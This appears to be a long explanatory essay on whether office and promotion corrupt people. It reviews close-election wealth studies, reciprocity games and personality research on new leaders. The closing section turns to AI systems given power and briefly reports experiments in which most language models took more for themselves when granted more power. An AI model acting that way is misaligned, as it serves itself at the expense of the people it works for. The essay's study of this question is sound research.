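Candidates who win by 30 points probably differ from those who lose by 30 in popularity, money and connections. There is much less reason to expect such differences between candidates who win and lose by half a point, since rain on polling day might have reversed the result. Only the winners take office, so if office affects an outcome such as later wealth, a graph of that outcome against the candidate's vote margin should jump at zero.

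In the notation introduced earlier, with m for the margin, the size of the jump is:

τ = lim(m↓0) E[Y|m] − lim(m↑0) E[Y|m]

The first term is the average outcome among winners as their margins shrink towards zero, and the second is the same average for losers. Their difference equals E[Y1 − Y0|m=0], the average causal effect of office on candidates in a tied race, as long as the averages of Y1 and Y0 change smoothly with the margin around zero. For Y0, this means that if nobody had taken office, candidates just above zero would have had about the same average outcome as those just below it.

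Hardly any candidate has a margin of exactly zero, so the researcher has to estimate the jump from candidates nearby. Suppose that without office, a candidate's wealth would grow by 10% a year plus 0.2 points for every point of margin, because popular people also do better in business. Office adds 4 points. If margins are evenly spread, a simple comparison of averages gives:

| Races included | Winners' growth | Losers' growth | Gap |
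|---|---|---|---|
| Margins up to 20 points | 16% | 8% | 8 points |
| Margins up to 10 points | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Margins up to 2 points | 14.2% | 9.8% | 4.4 points |
| Both trends extended to zero | 14% | 10% | 4 points |

A narrow window brings the gap closer to the true effect but leaves fewer elections, so chance has more influence on the result. Researchers therefore often use a moderately narrow window and fit a separate line on each side of zero:

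Y = a + τD + b·m + c·D·m

D is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The losers' line has slope b, the winners' line has slope b + c, and τ is the gap between the lines where the margin is zero. The estimate of τ can change with the width of the window, so a careful researcher tries several widths.

### Checking that luck decided

The close-election design fails if candidates can control whether they narrowly win or lose. For example, a mayor who runs the count might add 60 fake votes whenever he is 50 behind.

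Researchers look for such sorting by comparing the number of candidates who narrowly won with the number who narrowly lost. If 300 candidates from the governing party won by less than half a point and only 200 lost by less than half a point, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The count has to cover a particular group, such as one party's candidates or sitting mayors, because if the data include the winner and the runner-up from every race, each narrow win comes with a narrow loss. The numbers would then match even if every election were rigged.

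Researchers also check balance, meaning whether narrow winners and narrow losers were alike before the election in characteristics such as age, education and wealth. Chance alone would produce about one statistically significant difference in 20 such comparisons, but large differences in earlier wealth or political experience would cast doubt on the comparison between winners and losers. Balance on recorded characteristics makes balance on honesty more believable, although election records don't show how honest candidates were.

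### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing the winners and losers of close elections shows the effect of office only on people who ran for it, and only on those in tight races. A politician who nearly lost has reason to behave carefully before the next election, so office might corrupt politicians in safe seats more.

These studies also compare winners with losers rather than with people who never ran. Losing may itself affect wealth, for example by leaving a candidate with campaign debts. If losing slowed annual wealth growth by 2 percentage points and winning had no effect, winners would appear to gain 2 points. A new mayor might also steer contracts away from a defeated rival's firm, and the comparison would count the rival's loss as part of the mayor's gain. But some losers win the next election, which makes the two groups more alike and reduces the measured effect of office.

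Researchers also use close elections to ask whether one type of politician governs differently from another, for example by comparing towns where a woman barely beat a man with towns where a man barely beat a woman. Marshall (2022) proves that this comparison generally measures the effect of more than that trait. If a trait costs a candidate votes, a candidate who has it and still ties must have some other advantage, such as more experience. This would complicate any attempt to use close races between honest and dishonest candidates to learn what dishonesty does in office, because the dishonest candidates who came close might be unusually charming or rich. It doesn't undermine comparisons of winners with losers.

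### Winners' fortunes in India and Brazil

India requires candidates to disclose their assets, so researchers can measure how a politician's wealth changes between elections. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compares winners of state elections with runners-up. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and they also grew faster in close elections. Over a five-year term, this would leave a winner roughly 15 to 25% richer than a runner-up who started with the same amount.

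The gains were greater in more corrupt states and for politicians who held ministerial posts. An earlier version of the paper, *Private Returns to Public Office* by Fisman, Schulz and Vig, attributed the winners' advantage to members of the Council of Ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of candidates who had not won. This fits the idea that more power brings more money. But party leaders, rather than luck, decide who becomes a minister, and they may promote colleagues who are already good at raising money. The figure for ministers may therefore partly reflect this selection.

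Mayors in Brazil also have many opportunities to profit from corruption. *The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos 2025) reports that the average mayor oversees about $25 million in federal transfers over a four-year term, and that mayors often do the hiring themselves and closely oversee public contracts. Federal auditors examined 983 randomly chosen municipalities and found corruption in all of them, with an average of 55 instances in each.

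Bastos analysed more than 10,000 mayoral elections between 2008 and 2024 and found that the wealth of mayors and runners-up grew at similar rates, on average about 11 to 12% a year. In a stricter comparison of winners and runners-up from the same race, mayors' wealth grew 4 to 5 percentage points a year faster, but this result was not very robust.

The gain from winning varied widely between towns. Bastos used an index of institutional quality that covers local oversight councils and a town's financial and managerial capacity. Where the index was low, mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 points a year faster than that of runners-up. In towns without a local radio news station, the difference was 6 to 8 points. In towns with strong institutions or a local station, mayors did no better than the runners-up, or did worse.

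These are large effects. If a runner-up starts with 100,000 reais and her wealth grows by 11.5% a year, she has about 155,000 after four years. A mayor who starts with the same amount, but whose wealth grows 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points faster each year, has between 200,000 and 222,000.

Bastos concludes that accountability restrains mayors. This is plausible, but luck decided only who became mayor, not which towns had a radio station. Towns without one may also be smaller, poorer or further from the nearest prosecutor. Bastos found that mayors in the two kinds of town differed little in recorded characteristics such as age, education and occupation, which is some evidence against the idea that badly governed towns simply elect worse people. Candidates in those towns could still be more corruptible in ways these records don't show, which would also make the effect of office on them larger.

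### Congress before, during and after the Civil War

Comparing different periods within one institution avoids some of these problems. Querubin and Snyder (2011), in *The Control of Politicians in Normal Times and Times of Crisis*, studied candidates for the US House of Representatives between 1850 and 1880. They used the 1850, 1860 and 1870 censuses, which recorded people's wealth, to trace candidates who had narrowly won or lost their first race. They left out the slave states, because the census counted enslaved people as part of their owners' wealth.

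They found no unusual gains for members who served in the 1850s, the late 1860s or the 1870s. But narrow winners who served between 1861 and 1866 accumulated about 40% more wealth over the decade than candidates who lost and did not serve. For the average member this was about $20,000, or nearly $1 million in today's money. The pattern is visible even in the medians:

| Candidates in close first races | Median wealth, 1860 | Median wealth, 1870 |
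|---|---|---|
| Won and served during the Civil War | $22,000 | $55,000 |
| Ran during the Civil War and lost | $22,000 | $39,000 |
| Won and served in other years | $16,500 | $30,000 |
| Ran in other years and lost | $14,000 | $35,000 |

Wartime winners and losers had the same median wealth in 1860, which suggests that the two groups were comparable before the elections. Close races were also common in this period, with the winner getting less than 55% of the vote in about half of all races. The results therefore come from a more typical group of politicians than they would if most seats were safe.

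Querubin and Snyder suggest that the war gave members more opportunities to enrich themselves and reduced the scrutiny they faced. Annual federal spending rose from about $60 million to almost $1.2 billion, much of it on hurried contracts for an army that had been tiny before the war. A member could send business to a firm he had a stake in, or collect fees from a supplier he had helped. Local newspapers also reported less on corruption, perhaps because they were covering the war instead.

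Two further findings support this explanation. Wealth grew especially fast among members from states where the main military contractors were based, and among members of the committees responsible for most military spending. Members did not get those committee seats by chance, so ambitious or well-connected members may have sought them. But it is hard to see why a general advantage of being a congressman, such as prestige, would benefit these two groups most.

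Querubin and Snyder also compared two groups of winners, members who first won a seat in the five years before 1870 and members who first won one in the five years after. Both groups succeeded in politics, but only the first could have made money from Congress in time for the 1870 census. They did the same for other periods, and the results followed much the same pattern as those from the close elections.

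Historians' opinions of the period are harder to reconcile with these results. Several describe the 1850s as thoroughly corrupt, and many consider the presidency of Ulysses S. Grant, from 1869 to 1877, the most corrupt in US history. Yet the typical member of Congress gained no unusual wealth in either period. The scandals may have involved other officials or only a few members. Or newspapers may have uncovered more scandals because they had no war to report.

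### Why Swedish councillors gained nothing

Swedish candidates who won council seats in 1998 had clearly higher incomes afterwards than those who lost, but the gap had been almost as large before the election (Berg 2020, *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*). Comparing only the later incomes could therefore make it seem that politics paid well.

Swedish voters mainly choose between parties, so Berg compared candidates from the same party rather than simply comparing two candidates' votes. Each party's candidates have a final ranking, and if the party wins ten seats, the first ten people on it enter the council. With one seat fewer, the tenth candidate would have missed out along with the eleventh.

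The tenth candidate may have ranked higher for a reason that also affects income. Berg therefore used the rest of the ranking to estimate how income normally changes from one rank to the next, and looked for an extra difference between the last person elected and the first person left out. She found none, either soon after the election or up to 15 years later. This held for several measures of income, and she saw no sign of larger gains for candidates higher up the ranking.

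This is good evidence that a council seat in Sweden doesn't pay, but it is weaker evidence against corruption, because Berg measured officially recorded income, which would not include a bribe. Most councillors also have limited power. They keep their ordinary jobs and typically spend about eight hours a week on council work, and only around 8% of council members receive full-time or part-time pay for it. Some observers thought the councils only approved decisions others had already made. A Brazilian mayor who personally oversees contracts can offer much more in exchange for a bribe.

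The people who stand for Swedish councils may differ too. Winning a seat made candidates considerably more likely to win again, so many apparently wanted to continue even after learning that office did not make them richer. Berg takes this as a sign that money is not their main motive. If so, the lack of financial gains could partly reflect who seeks office in Sweden, and not only the limits on what politicians can do once elected.

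### Corruption, lawful gain or a change in reporting

A politician can get richer in office without doing anything wrong. Members of the Swedish parliament gain financially, but Berg (2020), in *Politicians’ Payments in a Proportional Party System*, attributes this mostly to their relatively high official pay. She compared elected candidates' incomes over time with those of a control group, rather than using the close-election design. Bastos cites a similar result from Finland, where a seat in parliament raised earnings by about 20,000 euros a year and a seat on a local council by about 1,000.

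Politicians can also gain lawfully after they leave office. Bastos cites research that nearly half of former US governors and senators join the board of at least one listed company, with average pay of $250,000. Using close elections in Britain, Eggers and Hainmueller found that a seat in parliament made Conservative members richer by the time they died, but not Labour members. The Conservatives' extra money came largely from company boards. Taking such positions meets the definition of corruption only if it breaks the norms that politicians are expected to follow.

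Official pay doesn't explain the Brazilian pattern well. Mayors in well-governed towns draw salaries too, and they gained nothing compared with runners-up. Pay could explain the difference between towns only if mayors in badly governed ones earned much more in proportion to their wealth. It can't easily explain the American pattern either, since a member's salary does not depend on whether their state makes rifles.

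Much of what mayors do wrong also doesn't show up in their wealth. In the Brazilian town of Itapetinga, the mayor's brother won 12 of 16 contracts for school lunches after the town published its calls for bids an hour before the deadline. Any profit from those contracts would appear in the brother's wealth, not the mayor's. In Paranhos, a rural electrification project worth about 70,000 reais benefited the mayor's farm. The farm became more useful, but a declaration of assets might not show this.

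A finding that politicians gained no wealth in office doesn't establish that they took nothing, because office can also cost them money. A mayor, for example, has less time to run his business. If neglecting it slows the growth of his wealth by 4 percentage points a year and kickbacks add 4 points, his wealth grows as fast as the runner-up's and he looks honest. Peacetime congressmen may have been in this position, since their median wealth grew more slowly than that of the candidates they had beaten.

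Politicians report their own wealth and have reasons to misreport it. In Brazil, the electoral authorities can check a declaration against tax records, and a candidate who lies risks disqualification and up to five years in prison. This should catch someone who gives the electoral and tax authorities different figures, but not a mayor who hides cash from both. Querubin and Snyder relied on what people told the census, and they also counted the servants in each household, who are harder to conceal than savings.

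Hidden money would make the estimates too low, but changes in reporting could also make them too high. Suppose that a candidate owns assets worth 100 and declares 80. She wins, journalists take an interest in her, and five years later she declares the full 100. Her declared wealth has grown by about 4.6% a year, although she has gained nothing. If winners often did this and runners-up did not, the gap between them would be about as large as the one in India. Changes in reporting seem unlikely to explain the results from Brazil, where the gains appeared in the towns with the least scrutiny.

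In India and Brazil, candidates declare their assets when they run, so researchers can calculate growth only for people who run at least twice. A mayor who has stolen too openly may not dare to run again, and leaving his gains out of the data would hide part of the effect of office. Losers who do well in business may give up politics, which would make the remaining losers look poorer than they should and exaggerate the effect. Both biases can arise even when luck decided the original election.

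Together, the wealth studies make a fairly strong case that some politicians enrich themselves improperly in office. Where the gains appear is more informative than their size, because pay and prestige don't explain why wealth grows fastest in corrupt Indian states, in Brazilian towns without oversight and on committees that buy military supplies. But these studies don't show whether the politicians had changed.

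### Returning favours in Zambia

In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark and colleagues (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an earlier election, some in office at the time and some not. Both groups played games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to repay what others do for you. They found that holding office made politicians more reciprocal.

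Researchers often measure reciprocity with a trust game. Two players might start with ten coins each. The first can send some to the second, the experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the second decides how many coins to send back. Returning many coins is not enough to show reciprocity, because the player may simply be generous. What matters is whether the player returns more to a partner who sent more. With s for the coins sent and r for the coins returned:

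r = a + b·s

Here a measures generosity and b measures reciprocity. A player with a = 6 and b = 0 returns six coins whatever the partner does. A player with a = 0 and b = 1.5 returns three coins to a partner who sent two, and 15 to a partner who sent all ten. If the partner sends four, both players return six and look alike.

The Zambian study compares candidates who narrowly won with candidates who narrowly lost, so luck largely determined who took office. This improves on the comparison of new and experienced councillors in West Bengal, who entered politics at different times and might have differed from the start. The Zambian comparison still depends on who agreed to take part. Defeated candidates who have given up politics may be harder to recruit than those who plan to run again and are still cultivating supporters. If these two groups differ in reciprocity, recruitment could reintroduce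 selection bias.

The winners also held office, so being chosen by voters might itself have made them more inclined to repay people, regardless of what they did in office. Laboratory experiments on elected leaders' gratitude have given contradictory results, so this explanation is hard to judge.

### A moral norm or practice for bribery?

Enemark and colleagues point out that reciprocity supports most political exchange, both honest and corrupt. A legislator who votes for a colleague's hospital relies on that colleague to vote for her road later. No court will enforce the bargain, so a parliament whose members never returned favours would struggle to agree on anything. On this reading, holding office strengthens a norm that most people approve of.

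Bribery depends on the same trait. Suppose a builder wants to pay a councillor 10 for a permit that is worth 30 to him but costs the neighbours 50. The builder can't sue if the councillor keeps the money and does nothing, so he will pay only if he expects the councillor to return the favour. He can rely more on a councillor who feels obliged to repay people than on one who would cheat anybody.

The two cases differ in who loses from the favour. In a doctoral thesis on what he calls back-scratching, Murray (2015) studied groups whose members exchange favours that benefit the connected few at the expense of the many. Researchers can't distinguish this from ordinary decency with a two-player game, because nobody outside the game loses anything. They would need a third player who loses money whenever the second repays the first. If officeholders returned more favours than defeated candidates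 even at the third player's expense, office would seem to have prepared them for corruption. If they stopped when someone else had to pay, decency would seem the more plausible explanation.

Without such a test, the Zambian result is evidence that office changes how politicians treat people who have done something for them, but not that it makes them corrupt. Repaying a partner in a game breaks no norm and may cost the player money.

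It is also unclear whether the politicians' values changed. The games seem to support this explanation more than the wealth studies do, since holding office gave nobody extra coins or moves. But politicians learn to expect that they will meet the people they help or disappoint again, and they may bring this habit into a game where it serves no purpose. *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress* (2023) treats it as an open question how much American legislators cooperate because they like to repay favours and how much because they expect to need each other later, and the same question applies in Zambia.

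Officeholders may also adapt to what people expect of the office. Portmann, Stadelmann and Eichenberger (2017) studied Swiss politicians who moved from the lower to the upper house of parliament, where the public expects members to follow their constituents more closely and their party less. After the move, the politicians did both. If Zambian voters and colleagues expect a councillor to return favours, the same process could have made the winners more reciprocal. Enemark and colleagues conclude that a society can design institutions to shape its leaders' behaviour. That may be true, but they estimated the effect of holding office as a whole, so their result doesn't show which part of the office to redesign.

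A doctoral researcher interviewed elected and appointed local officials in Malawi and Zambia, according to a grant report on Grantome, a database of research grants. The officials said they chose among several forms of corruption to get the most income. This income averaged about 40% of their salary, and they said they spent it on things like school fees and medical care. When scrutiny increased, they often switched to forms that were harder to see, less profitable for them and less costly for the public.

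People who admit to corruption have an obvious reason to say they did it for their children. Their account of switching is more useful because it affects how to read the Brazilian results. Some mayors who gained nothing in towns with a radio station may have found less visible ways to profit. But if those ways also pay less, the lower gains in those towns are at least partly real.

### What the differences between places suggest

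Narrow winners get much richer than narrow losers where there is much to take and little oversight, but the gains are small or absent elsewhere. If office reliably turned people into thieves, winners should get richer than losers in most places, which they do not. An opportunity effect would explain this pattern without any change in politicians' values.

The American case is the most persuasive because the institution stayed the same while the opportunities changed. Most members of the Congress that sat from 1861 to 1863 had won their seats in 1860, before the war began, so they could not have run for office to profit from army contracts that nobody had yet planned. An influx of profiteers therefore can't explain all the wartime gains, although it might explain some of the gains among members first elected later in the war.

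But the differences between places don't rule out a change of disposition. In the model by Bendahan and colleagues, a leader takes more than the norm allows only if she has the means and the gain outweighs her discomfort. Power might lower that discomfort equally in Sweden and Brazil. A Swedish councillor would then be more willing to steal but still lack the means, so her income would look the same as if she hadn't changed. A Brazilian mayor might steal because office gave him the means, without having become any more willing. Wealth records can't show whether either politician's disposition changed.

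Researchers could learn more by waiting until the narrow winners in Brazil's badly governed towns have left office, then giving them and the narrow losers a private test of honesty such as the dice task. If the former mayors cheated no more than the losers, the opportunities of office would probably be enough to explain their gains. If they cheated more, holding office would have changed them in a way that lasted after those opportunities were gone.

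## Do people change after they are promoted?

Studies of promotion survey the same people before and after they gain authority, which was not possible in the comparison of new and experienced councillors in West Bengal. They find small changes in how new leaders describe their own personalities, and some of these changes begin years before the promotion. Two of the main studies have conflicting results on whether new leaders become more or less conscientious. Neither measured corruption, and only a few studies have measured anything close to a moral trait.

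### What testing people twice can remove

Suppose managers score higher than other employees on a test of selfishness. If they were just as selfish before their promotion, their scores won't have changed, and a researcher who tests them twice will see this. Testing twice therefore removes any difference between people that stays constant. But people also change as they age, so researchers usually subtract the change among colleagues who stayed put:

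effect = (managers after − managers before) − (colleagues after − colleagues before)

If the managers go from 40 to 46 and the colleagues from 40 to 42, the estimated effect of promotion is 4 points. This estimate is correct only if the managers would also have risen by 2 points without the promotion.

Differences between promoted employees and their colleagues may not be effects of promotion, because employers don't promote people at random. *Longitudinal effects of employees big five personality traits on internal promotions* covered 1,774 employees of a multinational wholesale company, of whom 343 were promoted. Conscientious employees were more likely to be promoted and neurotic ones less likely. A constant difference in personality would cancel out in a comparison of how much each group changed. But some changes may come before the promotion, because an employer may promote someone who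 has recently become more confident, or an employee may change in order to be promoted.

This invented series shows average willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Years from promotion | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted employees | 40 | 44 | 48 | 47 | 45 | 44 |
| Colleagues who stayed put | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A researcher who tests everyone five years before the promotions and five years after finds a rise of 4 points among the promoted employees and concludes that power makes people bolder. Another, who first tests them one year before, finds a fall of 4 points and concludes the opposite. Both could be wrong, because these employees may have become bolder to win the job and then gradually relaxed, with power making no difference. Choosing colleagues who resemble the future managers five years beforehand doesn't solve the problem,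 because the two groups have identical scores at that point.

Frequent testing can show that the rise began before the promotion, but it doesn't show why. For example, a deputy may have been running the team for a year before she gets the title, in which case part of the early rise is an effect of power.

### German leaders on the way up and afterwards

The best evidence of change before promotion comes from Germany. *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2023) compared 2,683 leaders, 36% of them women, with 33,663 people who were not leaders. It used data from the Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys between 20,000 and 30,000 people every year. In *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an interview published by the Berlin science park Adlershof, Asselmann says they looked at the five years before and the five years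 after people became leaders.

Years before they led anyone, the future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious and willing to take risks than other people. They also felt more in control of their lives and trusted others more. This is a selection effect, but it does not particularly favor bad people, which fits the earlier finding that disagreeable people are no more likely than others to gain power.

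As promotion approached, the future leaders became still more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, and felt even more in control. These changes were clearest among men. Asselmann suggests that outgoing, daring people are more willing to accept a leadership job and more likely to be offered one. She also thinks employers may reward talkativeness and social dominance more in men than in women.

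In one study, people became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious after they started to lead, while their self-esteem rose. According to Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*, a German press release on the study, the traits that had risen before they became leaders returned to their starting levels, but the gain in self-esteem lasted.

The pattern for extraversion and risk-taking looks much like the invented series. Researchers who tested these people only once before promotion, several years early, and again soon after it could have concluded that leadership made them bolder. The yearly survey suggests that pursuing leadership made them bolder, or that employers picked people who were already becoming bolder.

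The fall in conscientiousness is harder to explain this way, because Asselmann and colleagues do not list conscientiousness among the traits that rose beforehand. It could have several causes that do not involve dishonesty. New leaders may relax once they no longer have to impress anyone, as Caro suggested politicians do. They may also have assistants to keep them organised, or now compare themselves with other hard-working managers and rate themselves more harshly.

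The changes may also be small. With this many people, a simple comparison between leaders and others would reach statistical significance at a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations, or about 4% of the typical spread between people. Nobody would notice so small a difference in a colleague, so statistical significance alone is little guide to how much leaders changed.

Leaders' moods show a similar mixture of selection and change. *Climbing the Career Ladder Does Not Make You Happy* found that leaders were happier and more satisfied with their lives than other people both before and after they started to lead, so most of the difference came from selection. But they became angrier once they were leading. Their anger may lead them to treat subordinates badly, or it may only reflect a more frustrating job.

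### Matched employees in the United States and Australia

In *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (2020), Li, Li and colleagues expected leadership to make people more conscientious and emotionally stable. They reasoned that a new role rewards some behaviour and punishes the rest, and that people's daily behaviour eventually becomes part of their personality.

Li and colleagues used two national surveys. Participants in the American one answered questions in 1995–96 and again about ten and 20 years later, and those in the Australian one did so in 2005, 2009 and 2013. From each survey, the researchers picked out people who supervised nobody in the first round but supervised somebody in the second and third. There were 90 of them in the United States and 431 in Australia.

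Li and colleagues used propensity score matching to find a fair comparison group. A propensity score is a person's estimated chance of promotion, p, given what the researchers know about them. In the American study, the scores were based on age, gender, education, income and five broad personality traits, all from the first survey. For each promoted employee, the researchers looked for up to two people who had never supervised anyone and had nearly the same score. The log-odds of the scores, ln(p/(1 − p)), could differ by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 0.7, for example, they could match a promoted employee who had a 30% chance with people whose chances were between about 27% and 33%. The matching gave them 161 matched employees in the United States and 818 in Australia.

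New supervisors became more conscientious than the matched employees in both countries, by 0.37 standard deviations in the United States and 0.12 in Australia. If the groups started out equally conscientious, the average new supervisor ended up more conscientious than about 64% of the matched employees in the United States and 55% in Australia. In Australia both groups became more conscientious, but the supervisors did so about twice as fast. Emotional stability did not change significantly more among supervisors than among the matched employees in either country. When Li and colleagues measured leadership by the number of people each American supervised, however, it was also associated with gains in emotional stability.

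The matching makes the groups alike on the characteristics that the surveys recorded at the start. The groups may still differ in ambition, which the surveys did not record then, or in anything that changed between the first survey and the promotion. In the United States, that interval could be as long as ten years.

Li and colleagues tested for one version of this problem, in which employers promote people who are already improving. Among people who were still ordinary employees at the second survey, those who had grown more conscientious since the first were not significantly more likely to become supervisors by the third. This makes that explanation less likely, although with such long gaps between surveys, the test could easily miss someone who improved in the year before promotion.

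The choice of who counts as a leader may matter more. If 100 employees become supervisors, and 50 gain 4 points in conscientiousness while 50 lose 4, the average change is zero. But if 20 of those whose scores fell then lose the post, the remaining 80 show an average gain of 1 point. Li and colleagues included only people who were still supervisors at the third survey, so they may have left out some whom leadership made less conscientious. Their comparison group leaves out employees who became more conscientious and then won a late promotion. Both choices would make leadership look better for people than it is.

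The reason for the change is also uncertain. In Australia, new supervisors increasingly reported that they had to work fast and intensely and had too little time. Once Li and colleagues accounted for this, becoming a supervisor no longer predicted any extra gain in conscientiousness. So a busier job, rather than authority over others, may have changed these people. Li and colleagues cite research in which people became more conscientious when they started their first job and less so when they retired, though neither event gives anyone much power. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

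### Why the studies disagree about conscientiousness

| | Asselmann and colleagues, Germany | Li and colleagues, United States | Li and colleagues, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New leaders | 2,683 | 90 | 431 |
| Comparison group | 33,663 non-leaders | 161 matched employees | 818 matched employees |
| Timing | Five years before and five after | Three surveys, about ten years apart | Three surveys, four years apart |
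| Who counts as a leader | People who started a leadership position | People who began to supervise and still did so at the last survey | The same |
| Conscientiousness after promotion | Fell | Rose by 0.37 standard deviations more than in the comparison group | Rose by 0.12 standard deviations more |

Timing could explain part of the disagreement. The last American survey took place 10 to 20 years after the promotion, so it could have missed an early fall in conscientiousness from which leaders later recovered. But the last Australian survey took place only four to eight years after the promotion, which overlaps with the German period, and it still showed a rise.

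The starting points differ too. The German leaders started out more conscientious than other people, and people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average on a second test. Matching largely avoids this problem because both groups start at about the same level. The jobs may not be comparable either. Li and colleagues counted anyone who supervised even one person as a leader, while Asselmann describes her leaders as executives, who probably have more freedom and fewer people checking their work.

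The questionnaires may also have contributed. Li and colleagues measured conscientiousness with only three or four adjectives, such as "organized" and "orderly". In the United States, people's answers to these adjectives agreed rather poorly with one another, although in a separate test on 150 people the short scales gave much the same results as longer questionnaires. New supervisors may also describe themselves as organised because they think supervisors should be. Li and colleagues reply that new supervisors would then have described themselves as calmer too, and they did not. This is a reasonable answer, but people may still feel more pressure to seem organised than to seem calm.

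Another matched study does little to settle how leadership affects personality. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* followed people for five years and reports that openness predicted moves into managerial and professional jobs and changed after them. Li and colleagues found no such change in openness, and Asselmann and colleagues found that it rose before promotion. The openness study also counted moves into professional jobs, and people in those jobs, such as newly qualified accountants, may have no power over anyone.

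The German study measures the timing of change better, but the American and Australian studies have fairer comparison groups. Since they found changes in opposite directions, the safest conclusion is that promotion has at most a modest average effect on conscientiousness, and that nobody yet knows whether that effect is positive or negative.

Conscientiousness is also a poor proxy for honesty. It includes being dependable, which might make a person less likely to steal, but it also includes being organised, which makes someone who does steal harder to catch.

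### Narcissism over 22 years

Narcissism comes closer to moral character. In *Climbing the corporate ladder and within-person changes in narcissism*, Wille, Hofmans and colleagues (2019) surveyed Belgian students just before graduation in 1994, when none had a managerial job, and again in 2009 and 2016. They calculated narcissism from 13 parts of a long personality questionnaire. Six of the 13 measure agreeableness, which includes being straightforward, modest and willing to help others, and low scores on these six count toward narcissism. Participants also reported their rank, from below management to top management in a large company.

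Average narcissism did not change significantly over the 22 years, but individuals changed a lot, some becoming more narcissistic and others less. Those who rose further up the ranks tended to grow more narcissistic, with a correlation of 0.35 between the two trends. This could be because power makes people self-important, because people who were becoming more narcissistic pushed harder for promotion, or because success outside work encouraged both trends.

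The order of events supports selection more than corruption. Students who were more narcissistic in 1994 rose somewhat further over the next two decades. But people who had reached higher ranks by 2009 showed less growth in narcissism between 2009 and 2016, although Wille and colleagues had predicted more. They suggest that narcissism helps people win leadership posts but harms them in the long run, so managers who already hold those posts have less reason to become more narcissistic.

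This doesn't rule out an effect of power. The first interval lasted 15 years and included most people's first promotions. If power made people more narcissistic soon after they got it and the effect then levelled off, narcissism would have grown less afterwards in those who had climbed furthest by 2009, as Wille and colleagues found. Testing people every year or two would distinguish these possibilities.

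Many people also left the study. It began with 934 students, but only about 360 completed the narcissism questionnaire again in 2009, and 224 of the 2009 group did so in 2016. Wille and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier scores between those who left and those who stayed. This suggests that the two groups were similar before people left, but it cannot show how those who left changed afterwards. For example, the comparison would miss a manager who grew arrogant in 2012, lost his job and ignored the 2016 questionnaire.

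### Status, entitlement and empathy

A recent study examined shorter periods. Jordan and Mahadevan (2026), in *Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion*, questioned 528 Canadian students three times, two weeks apart. They separated each student's usual level of narcissism and perceived status from temporary ups and downs, so that permanent differences between students could not produce the result. In simplified form, the part of their model that matters here is:

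narcissism at the next survey = a × narcissism now + b × perceived status now

All three quantities are departures from the student's own usual level. A positive b means that students who feel more respected than usual become more narcissistic two weeks later.

They found this pattern for grandiose narcissism, which is bold and arrogant, and for antagonistic narcissism, which includes entitlement and a willingness to exploit people. Narcissism also predicted later increases in perceived status, so the two may reinforce each other. But the results depended on which questionnaire they used. Jordan told the psychology news site PsyPost that the results should be considered preliminary (Dolan, 2026, *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status*).

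Feeling respected is not the same as having power, and no promotion took place, but the study is still relevant because admiration often comes with a high position. Jordan and Mahadevan also cite an experiment in which assuring people that they would achieve high status made them temporarily more narcissistic. If the promise of status is enough to change people, some of the moral effects of power may begin before they have it, and a researcher who first tests them shortly before promotion would miss those effects.

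There is less evidence on empathy. For *Becoming a Manager*, Park and Faerman (2018) interviewed 16 newly promoted managers at an American state agency five times about how they learned to understand their own and other people's emotions. The study describes growth in this understanding, whereas many accounts of power would predict that managers lose interest in the people below them. But managers who learn to read their staff may use this to help or manipulate them. The study was also small, and because everyone in it had been promoted, it can't show what the managers would have learned in their old jobs.

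### Honesty before and after promotion

No published study appears to test the honesty of the same people, or record their misconduct, before and after promotion and compare them with similar colleagues. The existing studies therefore cannot show whether promotion corrupts people. They do make it less plausible that authority over a few colleagues normally transforms a person's character, because the changes expressed in standard deviations are modest.

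These questionnaires could still miss a moral decline. Someone who has come to feel entitled to special treatment may not see it as entitlement. A manager who adjusted her idea of fairness to suit her conduct, like the players in Rustichini and Villeval's games, could sincerely report being as fair as ever. The average can also stay flat while a minority gets much worse, and a few corrupt managers can do more harm than many slightly improved ones can undo.

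Researchers could get better evidence from civil services and police forces that promote people by examination. They could give every candidate a private test of honesty, such as the dice task, before the results came out, and repeat it a year or two later. They could then compare candidates who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed, as researchers do with close elections. The first test would also capture any changes that candidates had made in the hope of promotion, which should be about equal on both sides of the pass mark. The researchers would also have to trace people who had resigned or been dismissed, since that group is the most likely to include people whom power had corrupted.

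## Which findings apply to an AI that is given power without seeking it?

Most of the politicians and managers in the studies of elections and promotion had wanted their positions. An AI system can receive power without competing for it. In 2025, for example, Albania appointed an AI system as a minister to tackle corruption. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) cites this appointment as one of several early uses of AI in government.

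Selection can favour bad behaviour even when no AI system seeks power, because developers and users choose which systems get it. So even if powerful people behave badly only because of a selection effect, an AI that other people put in charge could have the same problem. Evidence that power itself makes people behave worse may not apply to an AI, because some of the things that corrupt people may have no counterpart in one.

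Of the findings, the opportunity effect applies most easily to an AI, because it requires only a goal that new options can serve. Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, also provide more direct evidence. In the main experiment, most models took more for themselves when they had more power.

### Which human evidence comes closest

The closest human equivalent of such an AI is a person who did not seek power, so we need to know the effect of power on people who did not seek it. Neither the raw difference between powerful people and others nor a close-election study estimates that effect.

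Using them anyway can lead to large errors. In the invented population used earlier, power worsens non-seekers by 5 percentage points. Applying the raw gap of 35 points to them would overstate the effect sevenfold, and applying the 15 points from a perfect close-election study would overstate it threefold.

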